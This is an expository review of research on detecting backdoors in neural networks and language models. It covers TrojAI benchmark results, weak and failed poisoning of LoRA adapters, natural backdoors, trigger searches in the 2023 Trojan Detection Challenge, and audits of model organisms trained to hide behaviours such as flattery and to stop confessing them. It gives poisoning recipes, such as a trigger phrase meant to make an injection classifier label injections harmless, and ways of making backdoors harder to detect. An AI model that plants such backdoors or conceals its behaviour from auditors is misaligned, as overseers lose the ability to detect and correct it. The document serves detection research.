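TrojAI's testers rejected most models with unreliable triggers, so the program's official scores show little about how detectors handle weak backdoors. A weak backdoor might still be useful to an attacker who can present the trigger hundreds of times, or to hundreds of users, even if it usually fails. Weak backdoors also need fewer poisoned training examples and may change the model less, which could make them harder to detect. To test this, Reese and colleagues ran existing detectors on models that the testers had trained and then rejected.

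### Two tests on rejected models

For one test, Reese and colleagues picked models from the August 2023 question-answering round that did well on ordinary questions but fell short of the minimum F1 score of 0.75 on triggered ones. Most of these scored between 0.1 and 0.4, and none scored above 0.6.

Reese and colleagues ran every detector that the teams had submitted up to March 2024 and measured how well each one separated the weak trojans from the clean models in the original test set. Most detectors did slightly worse than they had with strong trojans, and the median drop in ROC-AUC was less than 0.05. The size of the drop was not strongly related to a detector's original score. They conclude that the detectors had not overfitted to strong triggers.

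Both tests used the same clean models, so the detectors must have ranked the weak trojans above nearly as many clean models as the strong trojans. Many of the detectors may respond to traces of the insertion rather than to the backdoor's behaviour. Reese and colleagues don't draw this inference, and the experiment allows other explanations. A model whose trigger works 30% of the time still has a backdoor, and trigger inversion might find a variant that works better than the original trigger. The rejected models also included slightly more that did relatively poorly on ordinary questions, and some detectors may have responded to that.

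The F1 score adds to the uncertainty because it gives partial credit. A score of 0.3 could mean that the model gives the attacker's full answer 30% of the time, or that its answers always share a few words with the attacker's. Without a clean model's score on the same triggered questions, it is hard to tell how much of the 0.3 comes from the trigger.

The other test used language models from the April 2024 round, and the results were much less consistent. Reese and colleagues found 12 rejected models that did well enough on the MMLU exam but in which every trigger had an ASR below 0.95, and ran each team's best detector on them. Four of these detectors had scored a perfect ROC-AUC of 1.0 on the official test set. On the weaker trojans, their scores fell by very different amounts, in the worst case to roughly the level of guessing.

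Some decline was likely even if weak triggers are no harder to detect. A score of 1.0 can only go down, and choosing detectors for their high scores favours those that were lucky on the official test. "Low ASR" (attack success rate) also covers a wide range, since a trigger that works 94% of the time would qualify. But a fall to the level of guessing is large, and it suggests that at least one detector depended on something that weak triggers lack and could not identify poisoned models from any trace they all shared.

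### Adapters whose backdoors failed

A better way to separate traces from behaviour is to test detectors on models that someone tried and failed to backdoor. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) includes a few such cases. A LoRA adapter is a small file of weight changes that a user adds to an existing language model. Lelle trained adapters for Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a model with about 1.5 billion parameters, to label prompts as harmless or as injections. An injection is an attempt to hijack a model with hidden instructions. The backdoor was meant to make the model label an injection as harmless when the prompt contained the trigger phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2". Lelle trained each adapter on the same 546 clean examples plus a varying number of poisoned ones.

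Lelle tested two kinds of detector. A behavioural detector puts about 20 different phrases in front of known injections and checks whether any phrase gets an unusual number of them labelled harmless. A weight detector measures how much the adapter changes each of 196 weight matrices, adjusts for their size, and calculates the standard deviation of the results. These are the ASRs and weight statistics for the 1.5B model:

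| Poisoned examples | ASR | Weight statistic (× 10⁻⁴) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7% | 1.024 to 1.052 (four adapters) |
| 3 | 0% | 1.060 |
| 5 | 0% | 1.101 |
| 10 | 1.7% | 1.113 |
| 15 | 31% (average) | 1.079 (average) |
| 20 | 73% (average) | 1.085 (average) |
| 25 | 100% | 1.111 |
| 50 | 100% | 1.133 |

An ASR of 1.7% is one injection out of 60, and a clean adapter also got that one wrong, so the adapters with 3, 5 and 10 poisoned examples are inert insertions. All three still have a higher weight statistic than any clean adapter. The one with 10 also has a higher statistic than the average for adapters with 20, where the trigger usually works.

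The behavioural detector gave the five-example adapter almost the same result as a clean one. Lelle calls this correct because the adapter has no functional backdoor, but also counts the adapter as poisoned when reporting that the weight statistic separates poisoned adapters from clean ones. The two detectors give different results for this adapter, and which one a benchmark marks wrong depends on whether it labels models by how they were trained or by what they do.

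This is the most direct evidence here that a detector can pick up a trace without a backdoor, but it comes from only one adapter for each of the three low counts and only four clean ones to compare them with. The three-example adapter's value is above the highest clean value by less than a third of the range of the clean values. Lelle also compared 19 weight statistics and highlighted the one that worked best on this set of adapters.

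The trace largely disappeared in a larger model, Qwen 2.5 7B. The same statistic had a ROC-AUC of 0.645 there, compared with 1.0 on the smaller model, and none of the other 18 statistics reached 0.70. The training seed affected the statistic more than the number of poisoned examples did. The backdoor was easier to plant in the larger model. Five poisoned examples, which had no effect on the smaller one, gave ASRs of 3% to 58%, depending on the seed. A benchmark builder therefore can't assume that a recipe that worked on one model, or in one training run, will produce a working backdoor in the next.

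A detector can also find a trace that the backdoor doesn't need, even in a model where the trigger works. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method that looks for words to which a model's fine-tuned weights respond unusually strongly compared with those of clean fine-tuned models. With the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 word fragments. But when Khilar reset every weight the method had examined to its original value, the ASR was still 0.97.

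### Strong backdoors that detectors miss

If detectors respond partly to how someone planted a backdoor, changing the training method should affect their scores even when the trigger keeps working. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, tested this with RoBERTa-base, a language model that they trained to classify either the sentiment of short texts or hate speech. The trigger was a rare word, a whole sentence or an unusual sentence structure. They used three training regimes:

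- Moderate training poisoned 3% of the examples and stopped when the ASR reached 70%.
- Aggressive training also poisoned 3%, but made the learning rate (how far each step changes the weights) five times as high and continued for 200 passes through the data.
- Conservative training poisoned only 0.5%, halved the moderate learning rate and stopped at an ASR of 70%.

All the backdoors worked reasonably well. The average attack success rate (ASR) was 75% to 98% with moderate training and 74% to 91% with conservative training. With aggressive training, it was 100% in five of the six combinations of task and trigger and 75% in the other. Accuracy on clean inputs was almost the same for all three kinds of training.

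Yan and colleagues then tried three detectors. PICCOLO and DBS use trigger inversion, while the third, a meta-classifier, learns from weight statistics of 100 example models, half of them trojaned. On trojaned models from a TrojAI round, PICCOLO had a recall of 81% and the other two had 69%. Across two tasks, three triggers and three detectors, aggressive and conservative training each made the backdoors harder to detect in 12 of 18 comparisons. In the most extreme case, the meta-classifier's recall on hate-speech models fell from 100% to 0%. In some comparisons, recall had little room to fall, because PICCOLO already found almost none of the moderately trained backdoors in the sentiment models.

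Trigger inversion usually starts from a guess and improves it step by step, which works if phrases close to the trigger already have some effect. An aggressively trained model responds only to the exact trigger, so the search has almost nothing to guide it. The model's weights have also moved much further than those of the example models the meta-classifier learned from.

Conservative training leaves enough guidance for the search, but the model may respond to the trigger too weakly for the detector to recognise it. In one example with a sentence trigger, Yan and colleagues report a loss of about 5.0 at the true trigger, compared with 0.6 after moderate training. A lower loss means more confidence in the attacker's label. A loss of 5.0 is hard to reconcile with an average ASR of at least 74%. Every successful attack has a loss below 0.7, so the failures would need an average loss above 17,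 or a probability of about one in 30 million for the attacker's label. The loss and the ASR were probably measured under different conditions.

These training settings are close to TrojAI's own. For one set of 420 language models, TrojAI's testers used learning rates between 1 × 10⁻⁵ and 4 × 10⁻⁵ and poisoning rates between 1% and 10%. The study's aggressive learning rate was 5 × 10⁻⁵, and its conservative settings were half of TrojAI's minimums. An attacker could easily make such changes without knowing anything about the detector. But the study covers only one fairly small model and simple misclassification, and it reports only recall for the models trained as part of the study. A detector with a different threshold might have caught more of the backdoors but produced more false positives.

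Detectors for image classifiers have a similar problem with light poisoning. Many of them calculate a score for each class, such as the size of the smallest change that makes the model put other images in that class, and report a backdoor if one class stands out. Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025), in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, note that the score of the attacker's target class comes partly from the trigger and partly from the class's ordinary features. Light poisoning can plant an effective backdoor while leaving the trigger's contribution too small to stand out. They therefore add a penalty when the search for such a change uses the class's ordinary features, so that whatever remains is more likely to come from a trigger.

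They also describe an attack in which the trigger also appears on correctly labeled images from other classes, and find it substantially harder to detect than an ordinary one. TrojAI's testers did almost the same thing so that a polygon trigger would work only on the intended traffic signs. Making a planted trojan match its description in this way can therefore also make it harder to detect.

Even heavy poisoning doesn't guarantee detection. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) combines two methods of finding poisoned training examples. With 10% of the training images poisoned on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the backdoor had an attack success rate of 97.2%, but the combined detector failed. The paper calls these two results "simultaneous, independent facts".

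### When the payload follows the trigger

A study of TrojAI's language models shows that ASR can seem to determine detectability when another factor is responsible. Reese and colleagues studied the first 40 of the 209 models trained for the April 2024 round, including ones that had not qualified. In the training examples, the fixed response came immediately after the trigger phrase for some trojans and could appear anywhere later in the text for others.

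For each trojan, they trained linear probes, which are simple tests of a model's internal state. The state is a list of numbers that the model computes at each of its layers as it processes a text. The procedure was as follows:

1. Run the model on texts that end with the trigger, and on texts that don't contain it.
2. Record the state at the last token (a word or part of a word) after each layer.
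3. Put a text in the "active" group if it contains the trigger and the fixed response appears within the next 50 tokens. Put all the others in the "inactive" group.
4. Subtract the average state of the inactive group from that of the active group. The result is a direction.
5. Score new texts by how far their states lie in that direction.

The ROC-AUC here is for telling active texts from inactive ones, not trojaned models from clean ones. Training a probe also requires the trigger and the response, which a buyer wouldn't know. The study therefore measures how clearly a trojan shows up inside a model when it fires, but doesn't test whether a detector could find a trojaned model.

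If only the triggered texts ended in "thermometer", for example, a probe could detect that word instead of the trojan. To control for this, the researchers ran one version of the experiment in which the texts without the trigger also ended with the trigger's last word. Probes on the model's input then did no better than guessing, but nearly all probes reached their full performance after about four of the 32 layers.

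Using the best layer for each trojan, the detector had an average ROC-AUC of 0.935, which is probably slightly too high because the best layer was chosen using the test data. The correlation between ROC-AUC and the trojan's ASR was 0.79 without the control and 0.82 with it, which makes it look as if reliable triggers are easier to detect.

Most of that correlation disappeared when Reese and colleagues separated the trojans by where the response appeared in training. When the response came immediately after the trigger, the average ROC-AUC was 0.998 and the correlation with ASR was 0.48. When it could come anywhere later, the average was 0.865 and the correlation was −0.20. The 0.48 has little practical meaning, because the ROC-AUCs in that group had a standard deviation of only 0.003. The high overall correlation seems to arise because trojans with an immediate response had both higher ASRs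 and higher ROC-AUCs.

The position of the response probably matters because the probe uses the model's state at the end of the trigger. If the model is trained to give the response immediately, that state has to reflect that the response comes next. If the response can come up to 50 tokens later, the state may not yet determine whether the model will produce it. A triggered text in which the response never appears also counts as inactive, even though its state may be similar to that of an active one.

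### Recognising forks and elephant skin

An image-classifier competition at SaTML 2024, a conference on secure machine learning, included both very reliable and very unreliable triggers. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes its 16 trojans, all planted in one network. Twelve came from an earlier benchmark, *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), and the organisers kept the other four secret until the end. The triggers were patches (small pictures pasted onto an image), styles (changes to the texture of the whole image) and natural features (ordinary objects in the photographed scene, such as a fork).

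For the 12 known trojans, each entrant had to produce pictures or captions that would help people identify the trigger. The organisers showed these to 100 survey participants, who chose from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. One of the entries, FEUD, came from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University who also worked on TrojAI. It first searches for an image that makes the network choose the trojan's target class, then generates a caption for that image, and finally uses an image generator to make it look more natural. Reese and colleagues give its results:

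| Trigger | Type | ASR | Participants who recognised it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiley emoji | Patch | 95.8% | 82% |
| Clownfish | Patch | 93.3% | 92% |
| Green star | Patch | 98.0% | 45% |
| Strawberry | Patch | 92.0% | 17% |
| Jaguar | Style | 98.1% | 13% |
| Elephant skin | Style | 100% | 5% |
| Jellybeans | Style | 96.0% | 27% |
| Wood grain | Style | 82.0% | 5% |
| Fork | Natural feature | 30.8% | 85% |
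| Apple | Natural feature | 38.7% | 3% |
| Sandwich | Natural feature | 37.2% | 88% |
| Donut | Natural feature | 42.8% | 76% |

The fork trigger works less than a third of the time, but 85% of participants recognised it, while only 5% recognised the elephant-skin trigger, which always works. On average, participants recognised 63% of the natural-feature triggers and 59% of the patches, although the patches had more than twice the attack success rate. For the style triggers, the average was 12.5%, the rate expected from guessing.

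FEUD's developers designed it mainly for patches, which helps explain its failure on styles. Its captions suggest that it sometimes recovered the target class instead of the trigger. The elephant-skin trigger makes the network answer "ice cream", and FEUD's caption for it describes a plate of food with a banana. The jaguar trigger makes the network answer "vizsla", a breed of dog, and the caption describes a dog standing in the grass. Most other entries also did poorly on styles. Casper and colleagues suggest that current techniques may be unable to interpret such triggers, or that people may be unable to recognise them even from a good picture.

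The low ASRs of the natural-feature triggers may also be misleading. The benchmark used a feature detector to find photographs that contained the right object. The fork in a photograph can be tiny or half hidden, so an ASR of 31% might mean that the trigger works almost every time on a prominent fork and hardly ever on the rest. If so, the trigger is much stronger than its ASR suggests for a method that generates a large, clear fork.

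Only five of the 16 trojans would have met the minimum ASR of 0.95 that TrojAI used for its April 2024 language models. Three of those five are style triggers, which participants could hardly recognise from FEUD's pictures. The same rule would have excluded all eight natural-feature triggers, including the four secret ones.

Entrants knew the target class of each secret trojan and could use any method to identify its trigger. All five teams identified the spoon, which had an ASR of 24.2%. Four identified the chair, which had the lowest ASR of all 16 trojans at 17.6%. The carrot (32.2%) and the potted plant (40.0%) worked more often, but only three teams identified each of them. The difference between three teams and five is too small to suggest that weaker triggers are easier to find. But the chair result shows that these methods can find a trigger that fails more than four times out of five,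 at least when teams know that the network contains a trojan and which class to examine.

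## Backdoor-like behaviour in models nobody tampered with

A detector's false-positive rate depends on which models the benchmark labels clean. Benchmark builders usually call a model clean because they trained it on unaltered data. Training this way shows that nobody planted a trigger, but the model may still have one.

One example is a network that has learned to recognise cows by the grass around them. Reese and colleagues describe another network, which sorts aerial photographs by type of facility. Many schools have a football pitch but few military bases do, so the network may mistake a base with a pitch for a school. An army that knew about this shortcut could build a pitch to disguise a base.

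Reese and colleagues mostly call this a "natural vulnerability" instead of a natural trojan, because "trojan" implies that someone meant to manipulate the model.

### Shortcuts and adversarial examples

Adversarial examples also make untampered networks fail, but an attacker usually has to compute a separate change for each image, whereas a backdoor trigger works on many inputs without further computation. An attacker also computes a universal adversarial perturbation after training, but can reuse it like a trigger because the same pattern works on most images.

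Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, call a weakness a backdoor only if it has four properties, none of which depends on how the weakness arose. The model must be accurate on ordinary inputs, and the trigger must cause the intended misclassification. The same transformation must work on most of the inputs under attack. A person must still classify the altered inputs correctly, although the trigger can be plainly visible.

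Tao and colleagues searched 56 normally trained models from the internet and found 315 natural backdoors, with at least one in every model. Existing scanners, designed for planted backdoors, found at most 65. In VGG16, a widely used image classifier, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture made the model assign 94% of 50,000 test images to one class. A planted patch they show for comparison covered 4.6%. In a classifier of film reviews, adding the word "tomatoes" reversed the model's classification of 90% of test reviews. The association may come from the review site Rotten Tomatoes, which supplied one of the two test sets. Tao and colleagues attribute natural backdoors mainly to the make-up of the training data.

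The count of 315 depends on a broad definition of a trigger. In one network, a fixed function computes a different pattern and position for each picture, and the network then classifies every cat in the sample as a bird. But an ordinary adversarial attack is also a fixed procedure that computes a different change for each picture, so the two are hard to distinguish here.

### What the TrojAI testers found

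TrojAI's testers had tried to limit such weaknesses by making their models accurate and training them against adversarial examples. To look for any that remained, Reese and colleagues took every team's best submission in each of the first 12 rounds and picked out the clean models that at least half the teams had misjudged. This gave 126 candidates among 1,730 clean test models, or 7%. The share was 4% to 14% in nine of the rounds, and the other three had only one or two candidates each.

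A candidate model doesn't necessarily have a weakness. If four teams each wrongly flagged 15% of the clean models, independently of one another, at least two teams would agree on 11% of them by chance. The largest group of candidates, 36 of 252, also comes from the March 2021 round of review classifiers, where some models labelled clean were poisoned. The detectors were right to flag any poisoned models among the 36.

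Reese and colleagues then compared the candidates' training settings with those of equally sized random groups of clean models. In the February 2021 traffic-sign round, the only setting that stood out was adversarial training, which tended to be stronger for the candidates. In the March 2021 round, half the candidates had been trained on one of the 11 datasets, a collection of Amazon grocery reviews. Those reviews may encourage shortcuts, or the detectors may have performed poorly on models trained on them. Neither pattern appeared in every round, and many clean models with the same settings caused no trouble.

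For more direct evidence, Reese and colleagues attacked the traffic-sign classifiers of September 2022 with patches computed to make a model give the same wrong answer on many pictures. The patches came in three sizes and went either on the sign or in a corner of the picture. The small patches on the sign covered 5% to 15% of it, as did the polygons that the testers had planted in the trojaned models.

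Large patches in the corner worked on nearly every model, probably because the network treated the patch as the main sign. Small patches in the corner typically worked on less than 20% of pictures. Small patches on the sign did better on average, but on clean models they never worked on more than 80% of pictures, while the planted triggers nearly always worked. Small patches showing random noise or unfamiliar signs almost always worked on less than 10% of pictures, so the computed pattern mattered, not just the presence of a patch.

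On poisoned models, the attack sometimes recovered the planted trigger. Reese and colleagues examined the small sign patches with an ASR above 80%. When the attack had started from a class with a planted trigger, 73% of these patches led to the same wrong class as that trigger, and most of the recovered patches resembled the original polygon. After they removed patches that overlapped with a planted trigger, clean and poisoned models were about equally easy to attack.

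Reese and colleagues conclude that planted triggers are effectively a different class of attack, that TrojAI's definition of a clean model still holds, and that natural vulnerabilities didn't appear to distort its scores. The gap in attack success rate supports the first point, at least for small patches on these models. The last point is weaker because only one of the round's 108 clean models was a candidate, so the experiment could hardly show whether the clean models that detectors flag are also the easiest to attack. They don't report how often a false positive coincided with a real vulnerability. They describe how to calculate the correlation but leave it to future work.

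### Scoring a shortcut

That calculation would need a number for how vulnerable each clean model is. Reese and colleagues propose one that compares a model's error rates on two groups of pictures. Both groups show the same class, such as military facilities, but differ in an attribute that shouldn't matter, such as the time of day. If the error rates are p and p′, the group sizes are n and n′, and the error rate of both groups together is q, the score is:

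S = (p − p′) / √(q(1 − q)(1/n + 1/n′))

The most extreme score over all classes and attributes becomes the model's vulnerability score.

Reese and colleagues tried this on a network that classifies satellite images. For military facilities, comparing images taken between 8:00 and 9:00 with all the others gave a score of −14.3. Comparing map zones 36 to 40 with the rest of the world gave −15.5. Chance can't explain scores this far from zero, even though they chose the most extreme of many possible time windows and zones.

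However, the score depends on the number of pictures as well as the size of the difference. Error rates of 40% and 30% give a score of 4.7 with 1,000 pictures in each group and 14.8 with 10,000. The method also assumes that the attributes are independent, which is doubtful here. Zones 36 to 40 lie between 30° and 60° east. If the times are in universal time, 8:00 to 9:00 is roughly late morning there, when many imaging satellites pass over. Both scores could then reflect one regional difference, and an attacker would gain little by choosing the hour.

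For language models, Reese and colleagues discuss natural trojans but experiment only on planted ones. They measured attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each earlier word. One Gemma 2 model had the planted trigger "thick" and another had "seriously". In tests with only five prompts per trigger, each trigger received more attention in its own model than in a clean model or the other poisoned one. They also examined a Llama 2 model's answers to one request for help robbing a bank, with and without its planted trigger. These tests suggest that a planted trigger changes a model's attention, but they don't measure how often natural trojans occur in language models.

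### A thousand planted triggers, none recovered

The Trojan Detection Challenge 2023, held at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, showed that a search can find working triggers that nobody planted, even in a model with many planted ones. Each language model contained 1,000 trojans, with ten triggers for each of 100 target strings, according to the competition's CodaLab page. In one example, the trigger was "Investing a chunk of my income fully into magic leap" and the target was a command that tampers with a Linux system.

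Entrants received all 100 target strings and the triggers for 20 of them. For each of the other 80, they submitted 20 guesses at the trigger. In *TDC 2023 Update*, Mazeika (2023) announced on behalf of the organisers that a summary would appear in the NeurIPS 2024 proceedings. Participants also published their own accounts. One of these, *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024), gives formulas for both measures.

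The first measure, which the organisers called recall, isn't the share of triggers found. It compares each planted trigger y with the most similar of the guesses x for the same target, and averages the results:

recall = average over y of [max over x of BLEU(x, y)]

BLEU is a score from 0 to 1 for how many words and short runs of words two texts share. The second measure, the reverse-engineered attack success rate (REASR), uses BLEU to compare the model's output on each guess with the target. A guess can score perfectly on REASR even if nobody planted it. The final ranking used the average of the two measures.

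Maloyan and colleagues report these scores for several automatic search methods:

| Method | Recall | REASR |
|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 0.105 | 0.052 |
| GBDA | 0.116 | 0.056 |
| UAT | 0.131 | 0.030 |
| ARCA | 0.077 | 0.358 |
| GCG, published version | 0.109 | 0.068 |
| GCG, winning team | 0.167 | 0.987 |

Randomly chosen sentences of a similar kind would get a recall of 0.14 to 0.17, because they share some words with the planted triggers by chance. The winning recall of 0.167 is therefore not clearly better than guessing. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) puts the random score at 0.14, which makes the best result a gain of 0.027, but still describes that result as too low for reliable audits.

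The winning team's average was 0.577, nearly all of it from REASR. Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024), who won the contest for the smaller model, write in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* that no entrant identified the planted triggers. Their own search could still produce every target string.

### What the other strings mean

GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) searches for a string that makes the target output as likely as possible. It starts with any string, uses the model's gradients to list promising replacements for each token, tests a sample of them, keeps the best one and repeats. Other strings often make the target output more likely than the planted trigger does.

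Straznickas and colleagues ran GCG starting from the planted triggers. It found nothing better nearby for about 33% of the triggers in the model used for the final ranking, and for 5.5% in the earlier practice model. After 50 steps, it had reduced the loss by 30% in the final model and 70% in the practice model. If a planted trigger had produced its target with a probability of 37%, those reductions would raise the probability to about 50% and 74%. A search for the strongest trigger therefore tends to move away from the planted one.

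It's less clear whether these other strings are evidence of tampering. Perhaps a thorough enough search can make almost any language model produce almost any short string, in which case a high REASR would not indicate whether someone had planted a trojan. Running the same search for the same targets on the original, untampered model would test this. Entrants had that model's weights, but neither Maloyan and colleagues nor Straznickas and colleagues report a success rate for it.

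A finding by Straznickas and colleagues suggests that the planting had a side effect. Their search for a target's trigger was much faster when it started from a known trigger for an unrelated target than when it started from random text, and it sometimes took only one to three steps. If the fine-tuning caused this, it is an insertion trace in the model's behaviour, and some of the unplanted strings may work because of it.

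Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built *ToxScreen*, a benchmark of about 800 backdoored language models. For every configuration, they also trained a matching model on the same data without the poisoned examples, which provides a useful clean comparison. In one test, they inserted about 24,000 random tokens and the planted trigger into roughly 150 prompts, one candidate at a time, and ranked the candidates by attack success rate (ASR). The planted trigger stood out wherever the backdoor was effective, so the ranking works when the trigger is among the candidates and the tester knows where in the prompt to put it, which a real defender might not know.

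Three gradient-based searches, including GCG, never recovered the planted trigger. They found jailbreaks, which are general-purpose strings that make a model comply with harmful requests. This isn't surprising for GCG, which aimed to make the model begin its answer with "Sure, here is", because a jailbreak does that as well as the trigger does. But Hughes and colleagues found that some poisoned models had become unusually easy to jailbreak, so such a string can be a sign of tampering even when it isn't the trigger.

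### Is the detector wrong?

Most benchmarks count it as a false positive when a detector flags a model because of an exploitable trigger that nobody planted. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2019) defend this practice in *TABOR*. Their detector uses trigger inversion, which they point out always returns some pattern, even from a clean network, so they treat any trigger found in a clean model as a false alarm. They also argue that ordinary defensive training removes many natural trojans but not planted ones, and that natural triggers are less robust and seldom succeed in the real world.

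A label based on origin also gives a buyer information that a test of behaviour can't. A buyer who knows that a supplier planted a trigger has reason to distrust everything else from that supplier, whereas retraining may be enough if the model picked up a shortcut from its data.

Tao and colleagues argue for labelling by behaviour, because an attacker can exploit natural backdoors as well as planted ones. They report that retraining can remove either kind with a loss of less than 2% in accuracy, so a buyer would want to know about both. Citing earlier studies, they also dispute that adversarial training does much to remove backdoors. TrojAI's candidates tended to have had more adversarial training than other clean models, which fits that view, though nobody confirmed that the candidates were vulnerable.

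The evidence conflicts on how strong natural triggers are. The patch for VGG16 worked 94% of the time, while no comparable patch on TrojAI's clean models passed 80%. Both results can be right, because the TrojAI models had defences against adversarial attacks and the patches had to resemble the planted polygons. Neither experiment tested printed patches on real objects, so neither settles Guo and colleagues' claim about the real world.

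A trojan's origin can be hard to define. Guo and colleagues describe an insertion method called Trojan Attack, which finds a natural trojan in a network and strengthens it by retraining. If models are labelled strictly by origin, the network goes from clean to trojaned when the retraining starts, even if the trigger already worked fairly well before the attacker changed anything.

The two rules give different answer keys:

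| Specimen | Label by origin | Label by behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Planted trigger that works | Trojaned | Trojaned |
| Planted trigger that never works | Trojaned | Clean |
| Exploitable trigger that nobody planted | Clean | Trojaned |
| No planted trigger and none found | Clean | Clean |

An origin key is easy to make because the builder only has to keep accurate records. But a detector scored against it loses points for finding real vulnerabilities that nobody planted and gains points for flagging insertions that have no effect, such as the LoRA adapter with five poisoned examples.

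A behaviour key requires someone to search every specimen, so its labels depend on the search. Tao and colleagues' method found a backdoor in all 56 of their models. A benchmark that used those labels would have no clean models, so nobody could calculate a false-positive rate or a ROC-AUC, and a detector that flagged every model would always be right. The labels also depend on the minimum ASR. At 80%, TrojAI's September 2022 models would all stay clean under the small-patch attack, but some could count as backdoored at a lower minimum.

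Labelling models by behaviour instead of origin can also make a detector look worse. Suppose a benchmark has 50 trojaned and 50 clean models, and a detector flags 45 of the trojaned models and 10 of the clean ones. Its recall is 90% and its false-positive rate is 20% when models are labelled by origin. A search then finds exploitable triggers in 16 of the clean models, including 6 that the detector flagged. If those 16 are relabelled as vulnerable, the detector has found 51 of 66 vulnerable models and flagged 4 of the other 34. Its false-positive rate falls to 12%, but its recall also falls, to 77%, because it missed 10 of the relabelled models.

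A detector that flags VGG16 is wrong if the flag means that someone tampered with the network, but right if it means that an attacker could fool the network with a small patch. Many detectors return only a suspicion score, which could mean either. Benchmark builders could record whether they planted a trigger in each model and the highest attack success rate that a specified search achieved on it. Developers would then have to say which of the two their detector is meant to predict.

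## Language models trained to have hidden behaviours for auditing tests

In most auditing tests on language models, the auditor (a person or another language model) has to describe what is hidden, not just give a suspicion score. The hidden thing could be an objective, a secret, or a habit that appears only with certain users or topics. Researchers call a model with a behaviour planted for study a "model organism", after the mice and fruit flies used in biology.

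*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues, is a well-known early example. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the researchers gave language models backdoors that stayed dormant until a particular trigger appeared, and these backdoors survived standard safety training. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better, which hid the behaviour more thoroughly. Wang, Bau and Wallace point out in *How to train your model organism* (2026) that because the backdoors had definite triggers, Hubinger and colleagues could measure the behaviour with the trigger present and with it absent.

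In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) planted a less definite behaviour. They trained a language model to please reward models, which imitate human raters and score a language model's answers during training, and to conceal this objective. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective. But all four teams examined the same model, and people who have learned its objective can't take the test again.

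### AuditBench's 56 models

Sheshadri and colleagues wanted more specimens and audits that anyone could repeat. They trained Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictional model called PRISM-4 with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version flatters every user, another gives Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback, and a third favours Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in two ways:

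- **Transcripts.** They trained the model on 3,000 conversations written to draw out the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones.
- **Documents.** They trained it on 40,000 invented documents about PRISM-4, describing fictional evaluations in which the behaviour came to light.

Many of these models confessed their hidden behaviour outright when questioned. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore added adversarial training, also in two versions. One trained the model to imitate answers edited to remove the confession. The other, Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), also penalised the original confessions and produced models that confessed less often. With four versions for each of the 14 behaviours, there are 56 models.

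To check that the behaviour was present, the researchers used language models to write 50 scenarios likely to bring it out and to score the responses. All 56 models passed by showing their behaviour more strongly than Llama without the added training. This is a much weaker requirement than the 95% attack success rate that TrojAI required of its April 2024 language models. The scenarios also came from nearly the same procedure as the training conversations, so the results don't show how far the behaviour extends to situations unlike those in training.

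The auditor, an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model and usually had one extra tool. It ended each audit by submitting ten guesses, and a language model decided whether any of them matched the planted behaviour. The agent audited each model 16 times with each tool. It succeeded in 35.5% of audits with chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool. Results depended heavily on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the model. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of audits on the easiest group (documents and imitation) and 22.2% on the hardest (transcripts and KTO).

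Allowing the agent ten guesses makes it easier to succeed by chance. An agent that knew the list of 14 behaviours could name ten of them without looking at the model and include the right one 71% of the time. The agent tested didn't have the list, but flattery and self-promotion are natural guesses about any chatbot. Running the same agent on Llama without the hidden-behaviour training would show how often its guesses match a listed behaviour by chance.

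Every model in the set has a planted behaviour, so false alarms do not lower the success rate. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove any quirks Llama already had. An agent could therefore report a real fault and get no credit, as could a detector that flags a natural trojan.

Twelve of the models, covering six behaviours, were also used to choose the tools' settings. One of the two highlighted results comes from this group. The agent found one model's scepticism about AI regulation in 1 of 16 audits with chat alone, and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal state into features with readable labels. The improvement may be real, but a result from a model not used to choose the settings would be better evidence.

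### Knowing about a behaviour and having it

A model trained on documents about PRISM-4 can learn facts about PRISM-4 without behaving like it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) separates learning a rule from following it. The training documents describe a fictional model, the "X100", that outputs a certain marker when it believes someone is evaluating it. The researchers then have to get the trained model to apply this rule to itself, either through the training alone or by telling it in the system prompt that it is an X100. AuditBench's system prompt likewise tells the model that it is PRISM-4.

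Sheshadri and colleagues count the early confessions as further evidence that the planting worked. A confession shows that the model has information about the behaviour, but only the 50 scenarios show the model behaving that way. The scenarios can't show that the documents alone produced the behaviour, because the adversarial training included another 1,000 conversations that demonstrate it.

This difference affects how to interpret the auditors' success. The best tool in AuditBench has the model continue the openings of many different texts, without chat formatting. With this tool, the agent succeeded in 87% or 83% of audits of models trained on documents, depending on the adversarial training. Its overall average was 58.0%, which implies a success rate of about 31% on models trained on transcripts.

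Sheshadri and colleagues note that the tool suits the format of the training documents. A model trained on 40,000 documents about PRISM-4 may write another one, and the auditor can read about the behaviour without seeing the model exhibit it. This is an insertion trace, because a model that had picked up the same behaviour in ordinary training would have no such documents to reproduce.

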